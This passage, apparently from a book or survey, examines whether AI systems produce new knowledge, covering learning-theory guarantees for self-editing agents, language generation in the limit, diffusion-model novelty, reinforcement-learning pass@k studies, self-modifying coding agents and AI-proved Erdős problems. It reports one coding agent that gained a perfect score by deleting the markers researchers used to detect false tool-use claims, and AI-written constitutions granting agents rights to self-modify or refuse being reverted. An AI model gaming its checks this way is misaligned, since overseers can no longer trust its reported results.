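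Wang and colleagues also prove that a badly chosen utility function can drive an agent across the boundary. Suppose the weather program has 20 records, and its utility function rewards fit to those records plus a small bonus for capacity. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any 20 records taken at different temperatures exactly, so raising the degree to 19 increases both terms. Raising it to 20 keeps the perfect fit and increases the bonus, and the program can prove that the same holds at every later step. The proof depends on the capacity bonus, which few designers would include. Without it, the agent could still grow too far if growth improved its fit, but the proof no longer shows that it will.

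### A safeguard for accepting edits

The safeguard that Wang and colleagues propose, called Two-Gate, uses a second set of examples that plays no part in training. An edit has to pass two tests:

1. The new model's error on the second set must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that the sample bound allows, and τ is a margin the designer chooses.
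2. The new model must belong to a family fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most a limit K.

The old model may be up to ε better than it looks and the new one up to ε worse. If the sample bound holds, an apparent improvement of 2ε + τ therefore means a real improvement of at least τ. This also limits how many edits the agent can accept. If it starts with an error of 0.40, the best model in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 15 edits.

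Two-Gate is very conservative. In the illustration above, with a VC dimension of 10 and 5,200 examples in the second set, ε is about 0.05, so an edit must appear to reduce the error by 0.12 to pass. An edit that actually reduced the error from 0.40 to 0.35 would usually fail.

The limit K can grow with the number of examples, for example in proportion to its square root. The sample bound then still shrinks to zero, and the agent can keep adopting richer models as long as new data arrive. Each guarantee applies to only one sample size, and none covers the whole process.

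The 2025 version included an experiment with a classifier that could raise the degree of its polynomial up to 30, using 150 training examples and 60 in the second set. One policy accepted every increase that did not worsen the fit to the training data and ended with an error of 0.409 on new examples. Two-Gate ended with 0.350, the lowest error any model could expect, because the researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random.

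The result supports a limit on capacity less strongly than it seems to. The limit was 31, which is the VC dimension of polynomials of degree 30 in one variable. If Wang and colleagues measured capacity this way, the limit never excluded anything, and the second set of examples accounted for the whole difference. They also set the constant c to 0.1. With c = 1 and 60 examples, an edit would have had to reduce the error by more than 1.5, which is impossible. The 2026 version omits the experiments.

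In the final version, Two-Gate's guarantee also assumes either that the agent cannot edit the rule that approves edits, or that any new rule must respect the same limit. As in the regress argument, some rule stays outside the agent's control. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) suggests keeping that rule in an external approval system or in protected hardware.

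That paper raises the concern that a self-modifying system might keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. Its experiment used a fixed hypothesis class, stopping one learner early and letting another continue. Accuracy on ordinary examples was almost the same, 0.917 for the first and 0.915 for the second, but the gap between error on new examples and on training examples rose from 0.030 to 0.058. When both learners then received the same small set of corrections, the first gained 0.0050 in accuracy on similar cases and the second 0.0044. The reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033, were much larger than the difference between these gains, so the result is only a hint that the second learner was harder to correct. The paper describes the study as a toy illustration.

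### Learners that do well without the guarantee

A system can still learn well after losing a distribution-free guarantee. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks memorised the labels, which showed that their capacity was far too high for the sample bound to be useful. But when the same kinds of network were trained on the same pictures with correct labels, they recognised new pictures well. The bound has to cover the worst possible distribution, and real pictures are far from that case.

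Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized model may do well, but argue that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. They may be right, though none of their theorems shows this. Polynomials are also notorious for fitting noise, so they are a poor guide to what neural networks would do.

Weaker guarantees, such as the regret bound for Solomonoff's mixture, hold even when capacity is unlimited. Similarly, an agent might work through classes of increasing capacity, moving to a richer one only when the better fit outweighs a penalty for its size. Given enough data, it can then come close to any particular hypothesis in any of the classes, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them. So an agent with no limit on the hypotheses it can reach may still learn each one eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how long that will take.

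The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. But an agent that acts in the world influences what it sees next, so changing its behaviour can change its data. The theorem does not cover new concepts or goals, except where they alter the set of models the agent can reach.

### Identifying a language from examples

A system that writes sentences or proofs, unlike one that predicts rain, has to produce things that are both new and correct. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, one of the originators of trial-and-error computation, introduced a model of language learning that researchers have since adapted to this task. In this model, a language is any set of strings, and sets of numbers work just as well.

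The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly chooses one as the target and shows the learner only members of that language, one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every member. After each example, the learner guesses which language is the target, but is never told whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if from some point on its guess is always correct.

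Gold proved that no method can do this for some quite simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with sequences of evenly spaced integers, but a smaller family is enough to show it. Let Z be the set of all integers and let Aₙ be the set of integers from −n upwards, so A₀ = {0, 1, 2, …} and A₁ = {−1, 0, 1, 2, …}.

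The adversary starts by showing 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the learner never guesses A₀, the adversary continues forever, so the target is A₀ and the learner fails. The learner must therefore guess A₀ at some point. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped until the learner guesses A₁. It then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, which makes Z the target, but the learner never settles on Z.

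This family has a VC dimension of only 1, because any set in it that contains a number also contains every larger number. By the sample bound, a modest number of labelled examples would be enough to predict membership accurately. Identification is harder, partly because the learner must find exactly the right set and partly because it never sees examples from outside that set.

### Producing new members without knowing the language

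Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting but required the learner to output a string after each example instead of naming the target language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target language and is not among the examples so far. All the candidate languages must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings.

This is easy for the family above. The learner can add one to the largest number it has seen, and the result belongs to every set in the family, so it succeeds without ever determining whether the target is Z.

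Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some method succeeds for every list of candidate languages, as long as the learner can check whether any given string belongs to any given language on the list. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) explains that the obvious method, using the first language on the list that fits the examples, can fail. If Z is first on the list, it fits any examples from A₁, so the learner would never abandon it and might keep producing numbers like −5.

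The method that works uses a chain of languages, described in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). A language joins the chain if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t, the learner considers the first t languages and outputs any new member of the last one in the chain. Suppose the list is Z, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and the target is A₁:

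| Step | Number shown | Languages considered | Last in the chain | Possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Z | Z | −5 (wrong) |
| 2 | 1 | Z, A₀ | A₀ | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | Z, A₀, A₁ | A₁ | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Z, A₀, A₁, A₂ | A₁ | 4 |

At step 3 the example −1 rules out A₀. At step 4 A₂ fits the examples but does not lie inside A₁, so it stays out of the chain. From step 3 onwards, every output is correct.

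The same reasoning works for any list. Only finitely many languages come before the target. If one of them lacks some member of the target, the adversary will eventually show that member, which rules that language out. Once all such languages are ruled out, every earlier language that still fits contains the whole target, so the target joins the chain. Any language later in the chain lies inside the target, so its members are safe to output. A program cannot directly check whether one infinite set lies inside another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's full algorithm compares larger and larger finite parts of them.

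The learner does not know when it has made its last mistake, and in general no fixed number of examples guarantees that it will be right from then on. Finite families of candidates are an exception. Suppose the candidates are the even numbers and the primes. After seeing only 2, the learner cannot be sure that any new number belongs to the target, because 2 is the only even prime. A second, different example rules out one of the candidates. In general, once the learner has seen more examples than the largest finite overlap between candidates, the candidates that still fit must share infinitely many members, all of which belong to the target. The learner can therefore be certain of its output while several candidates remain. Identifying the target may have no such fixed number, even with two candidates. If one candidate is all positive integers and the other is the even ones, both remain possible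 after any number of even examples.

An intermediate guarantee would let the number of examples needed depend on the target, but not on the order in which the adversary shows the target's members. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports a proof by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju that no method can achieve this in general if it can only ask whether a given string belongs to a given language. Later work has varied the conditions further, for example by limiting the learner's memory (*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, 2026).

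### The price of breadth

Adding one to the largest number seen is a trivial method, but its output is always new and correct. A program that printed "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 2 = 4" and so on would likewise produce endless new truths of arithmetic. People usually also want a system that generates text or ideas to be able to produce a good part of what is valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm can fail in this respect. Early on, it may use a language that is too large and produce strings outside the target, which they compare to a language model's hallucinations. Later, it may draw its output from smaller and smaller parts of the target, which they compare to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. If the target in the example is Z, the last language in the chain soon becomes Aₙ, where −n is the smallest number shown so far. The learner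 will then never produce a number smaller than those it has seen, although infinitely many are valid.

They left open whether every method must give up breadth, a question that Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also took up. In many families, no method can achieve complete breadth. Suppose that after each example the learner has a set of strings it can output, and that this set must eventually match the unseen part of the target exactly. The adversary that defeated identification also defeats this learner. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's set is exactly the rest of A₀, then shows −1 and continues until the set is exactly the rest of A₁, and so on. The target is Z, and the learner's set has left out almost all the negative numbers infinitely many times.

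Kalavasis and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a large class of models, including those that predict text one piece at a time. If a family of languages cannot be identified from examples, no such model can both avoid invalid output and eventually cover the whole target. They also proved that, for every list of languages, a learner can do both if it also sees examples of what is not in the target. In the family above, the learner could assume Z until it learned that some integer was not a member, and then look for the boundary.

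Partial breadth is easier to achieve than complete breadth. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured breadth by density, the proportion of the target that the outputs cover in the long run. Among the whole numbers, for instance, the even numbers have density one half and the squares have density zero. The original algorithm's outputs can have density zero in the target, but Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that always achieves a positive density and still makes only finitely many errors. They also showed that the strongest forms of breadth may require a learner to alternate forever between broad and narrow hypotheses.

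The learner does not find a language missing from its list in any of these results. A diagonal argument much like Putnam's against computable predictors shows that no program could list all the computable languages, so the target may always be one that the designer left out. The strings the learner produces are new relative to the examples, but anyone with the list could have written them down. The learner can produce them reliably without ever identifying the language, so correct new output is poor evidence that a system has found the rule behind its data. A system will often need someone to tell it what the rule excludes before it can cover everything the rule allows without error.

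## What trained systems have produced

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner produces new strings by an explicit rule. A trained neural network also produces output not in its training data, but nobody writes down the rule it learns, so it is harder to tell where the new material comes from. Researchers can now largely calculate this for one kind of image generator.

### New images from a limit on the network

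To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo each step. The network then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Perfect training would make such a network useless as a source of new pictures, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain. For training pictures y₁, y₂ and so on, the ideal network changes a noisy image x in proportion to

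W₁(a·y₁ − x) + W₂(a·y₂ − x) + …

Here a is the factor by which the noising process has faded the pictures, and each weight W is the probability that x is a noisy version of the corresponding picture. As x moves closer to one picture, that picture's weight grows and pulls x closer still, until x is an exact copy of it.

Real networks do not reach this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which correct each pixel using only a small patch of the image around it and apply the same rule at every position. The best solution under these restrictions moves each patch towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any picture and any position, so the resulting image is a mosaic of training patches.

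In the simplest example, the training set has one black picture and one white one. With patches of three by three pixels, an image is a possible output if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition. An image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around can have more than 4.8 million such patterns, whereas the ideal network could produce only the two training images.

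Kamb and Ganguli then adjusted their formula's patch size to match each of several trained networks and gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise. On four collections of small pictures, the median r² for the best-fitting network was at least 0.90, reaching 0.96 for faces (1 would be a perfect match). The formula also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process each patch is only a few pixels wide, so the number of legs elsewhere in the image can't affect what is generated in any one part.

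The theory matched a network with attention less closely. Attention lets distant parts of an image affect one another. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. Many image generators use attention, so the theory explains only part of what they do. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the theory's explanation as a "potential mechanism".

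These images are new relative to the training set, but someone with the training images and the patch sizes could calculate most of them without training a network. This is consistent with the view that a program only works out the consequences of what people put into it. However, a prediction based on the objective alone would have been wrong, because the new images come from the architecture, which is also part of the specification and prevents the network from achieving its objective.

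### Counting successes over many attempts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Many then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a mathematical or programming problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. This makes models better at such problems, but possibly only by making them more reliable at what they could already do.

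Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance for one problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

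| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@16 | 55% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when allowed many. This held for several families of models and several kinds of problem. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training had left the models unable to solve some problems the base models could solve.

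When k is high, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand and also used programming problems, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

A language model gives almost every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts, pass@k approaches 100% for both the base model and the trained model. The same is true of a program that types random characters. The claim that solutions are "already present" in the base model is therefore informative only for a stated number of attempts.

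An average score can also fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems. If training enables a model to solve five problems that the base model could not, but the model loses the ability to solve ten others, its pass@256 falls.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning can reward only attempts that a model makes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. But practice on easier problems may raise that rate, so the model may later earn rewards on a problem where it earned none at first.

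This may be why longer training had different results. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematical tests, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell or barely changed, as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

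Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), invented functions on text strings and gave them meaningless names, so that they knew what the model had already learned. They taught it each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle longer chains than it had practised. Neither practice on single functions nor ordinary training on correct solutions to the same two-function problems had this effect.

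The model gained a general ability to combine functions, not just a higher success rate on problems it could already solve. But it combined functions it already had, much as Margolis and Laurence's dancer assembled a new dance from known moves. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model gained a concept it could not previously express.

A later experiment settles part of the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond a base model's limit. The model then receives a teacher's guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what it learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

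Training can extend the range of problems a model can solve in 256 attempts. But in this method the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result does not show that rewards alone would have been enough. In all these experiments, training changed only the network's weights, and the final model was one the network could have represented from the start.

### Agents that edit their own code

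A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary software, which includes instructions for the model, tools for reading and editing files, and a procedure for choosing the next step. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system that rewrites this software. The system makes a change and tests the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before each change.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects a parent, which edits its own code to produce a child, and the child attempts a set of programming tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent, because its descendants may still do well.

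After 80 rounds, the best agent completed 50% of a set of real software repair tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits included adding more precise tools for viewing and changing files, and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them.

Programmers already used such methods, but the first agent's code did not contain them. They most likely came from the language model, whose training data probably described them. The system never changed that model's weights and could not edit the code that maintained the archive and selected parents. The researchers chose the tasks.

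An agent could also satisfy the fixed score without doing what the researchers intended. In a side experiment, they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. This method was unforeseen, but it gives no reason to think that the agent had acquired a new final goal.

Related systems can change other parts of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running, and Live-SWE-agent, which develops new tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine differs in how it chooses parent agents, basing the choice on the performance of each agent's whole line of descendants.

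According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved at tasks in different fields. The paper calls them "fully open-ended", but its evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Such a system still needs something to run its new code, and if it keeps the edits that raise a score, it also needs tests to produce that score. Repeated selection on the same tests can favour agents that do well only on those tests, a risk that Wang and colleagues' capacity limit was meant to control.

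### Open problems under a fixed budget

Mathematics provides a stricter test, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Nobody then has to trust the model that wrote the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested AI models on 68 of them, all conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, selected the conjectures. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

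A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

One of the five results answers a question that Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reduced the largest member to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small, though its proof does not give the size of the set needed to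 reach a given fraction.

Another result is a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which is roughly that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It works by counting certain orderings of the network's points in two ways and comparing the totals.

The theorems are new to mathematicians, but none goes beyond its starting axioms. The checker rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside the three that Lean normally allows, which rules out steps like adding a consistency statement as an axiom. If one of the conjectures were independent of Lean's axioms, no submission could succeed.

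### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

The claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), so this figure is not quite a success rate. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

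OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

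Some of the other results have better support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through this release. Its list links to OpenAI's papers and Lean proofs. Results with neither a Lean proof nor an independent review remain the developer's claims.

Even a machine-checked proof may leave people without an explanation. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans apparently still understood almost none of the released proofs.

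The proof that Lean checks may also differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

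In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is one part of another famous problem. On 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted the result. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but told reporters that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) notes that the written proof was still unpublished.

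### New methods and new concepts

A theorem that a model seems to have discovered may already be in the literature, and even a new one may not need a new method. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already published. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI later solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques, with the exception of a few famous problems that had been the subject of numerous papers.

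Some evidence suggests that trained systems have produced new methods. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. The branch already existed, but its connection to the problem was new, and other people could use it.

Astra also found three proofs of one of Bloom's conjectures, which concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n, and its other two proofs give weaker bounds. Bloom thinks the three arguments are distinct, though all use elementary methods.

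Other results depend more clearly on earlier work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to one that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted the method, and that OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins.

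Evidence for new mathematical concepts is much weaker. None of the five Erdős solutions, as Bloom summarises them, introduces a concept that changes how mathematicians think about the subject. It was Bloom who recast the distinct sums argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. But mathematicians have had little time to study the proofs, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

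The benchmark also isn't designed to find new concepts. Each problem is stated in terms mathematicians already use, and people have already judged the problem worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to come up with the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. A proof may introduce its own definitions, but they must be built using Lean's existing rules, as FERMAT's definition of multiplication was built using a template.

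### A constitution for AI agents

Unlike mathematics, law has no formal checker, so people have to judge the results. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) looked for what Boden called transformational creativity. They asked language models to write a constitution for a community of AI agents, a subject on which human law offers little direct precedent. In each session, one model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted. Six families of models produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

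To measure novelty, Ricaud and Galushko represented each clause's wording and meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated its distance from passages in human constitutions and from passages in digital-rights law. Only one clause was extremely far from both. It limited an agent to using 2% of its computing power a day to copy itself, and required permission for anything beyond routine maintenance. Even this clause resembled a familiar quota with a licence. The measure also responds to vocabulary, so technical words can make an ordinary legal idea look new.

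Ricaud and Galushko therefore read the clauses on four topics closely. Most of these clauses combined an existing legal idea with a technical fact about AI, such as privacy with encrypted memory. The clauses they considered closest to transformational creativity concerned an agent's right to return to an earlier version of itself, or to refuse to be returned. Human law has no such right. But no clause addressed whether an agent's consent would still bind the different agent that existed after the change.

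Ricaud and Galushko concluded that the models recombined ideas well but lacked transformational creativity. The evidence that they recombined ideas well is stronger. A model can have a new idea without working out its consequences, and Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that the debate format may have left little room for detail. They also point out that human lawmakers usually borrow from other legal systems, so a typical human constitution might not pass the test for transformational creativity either.

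The clauses on self-modification had the same weakness. Forty-one of the 49 gave agents a right to modify themselves, and some extended that right to the agents' goals and values. The models seem to have treated self-modification as a form of learning, and no constitution distinguished adapting to experience from rewriting one's own objectives.
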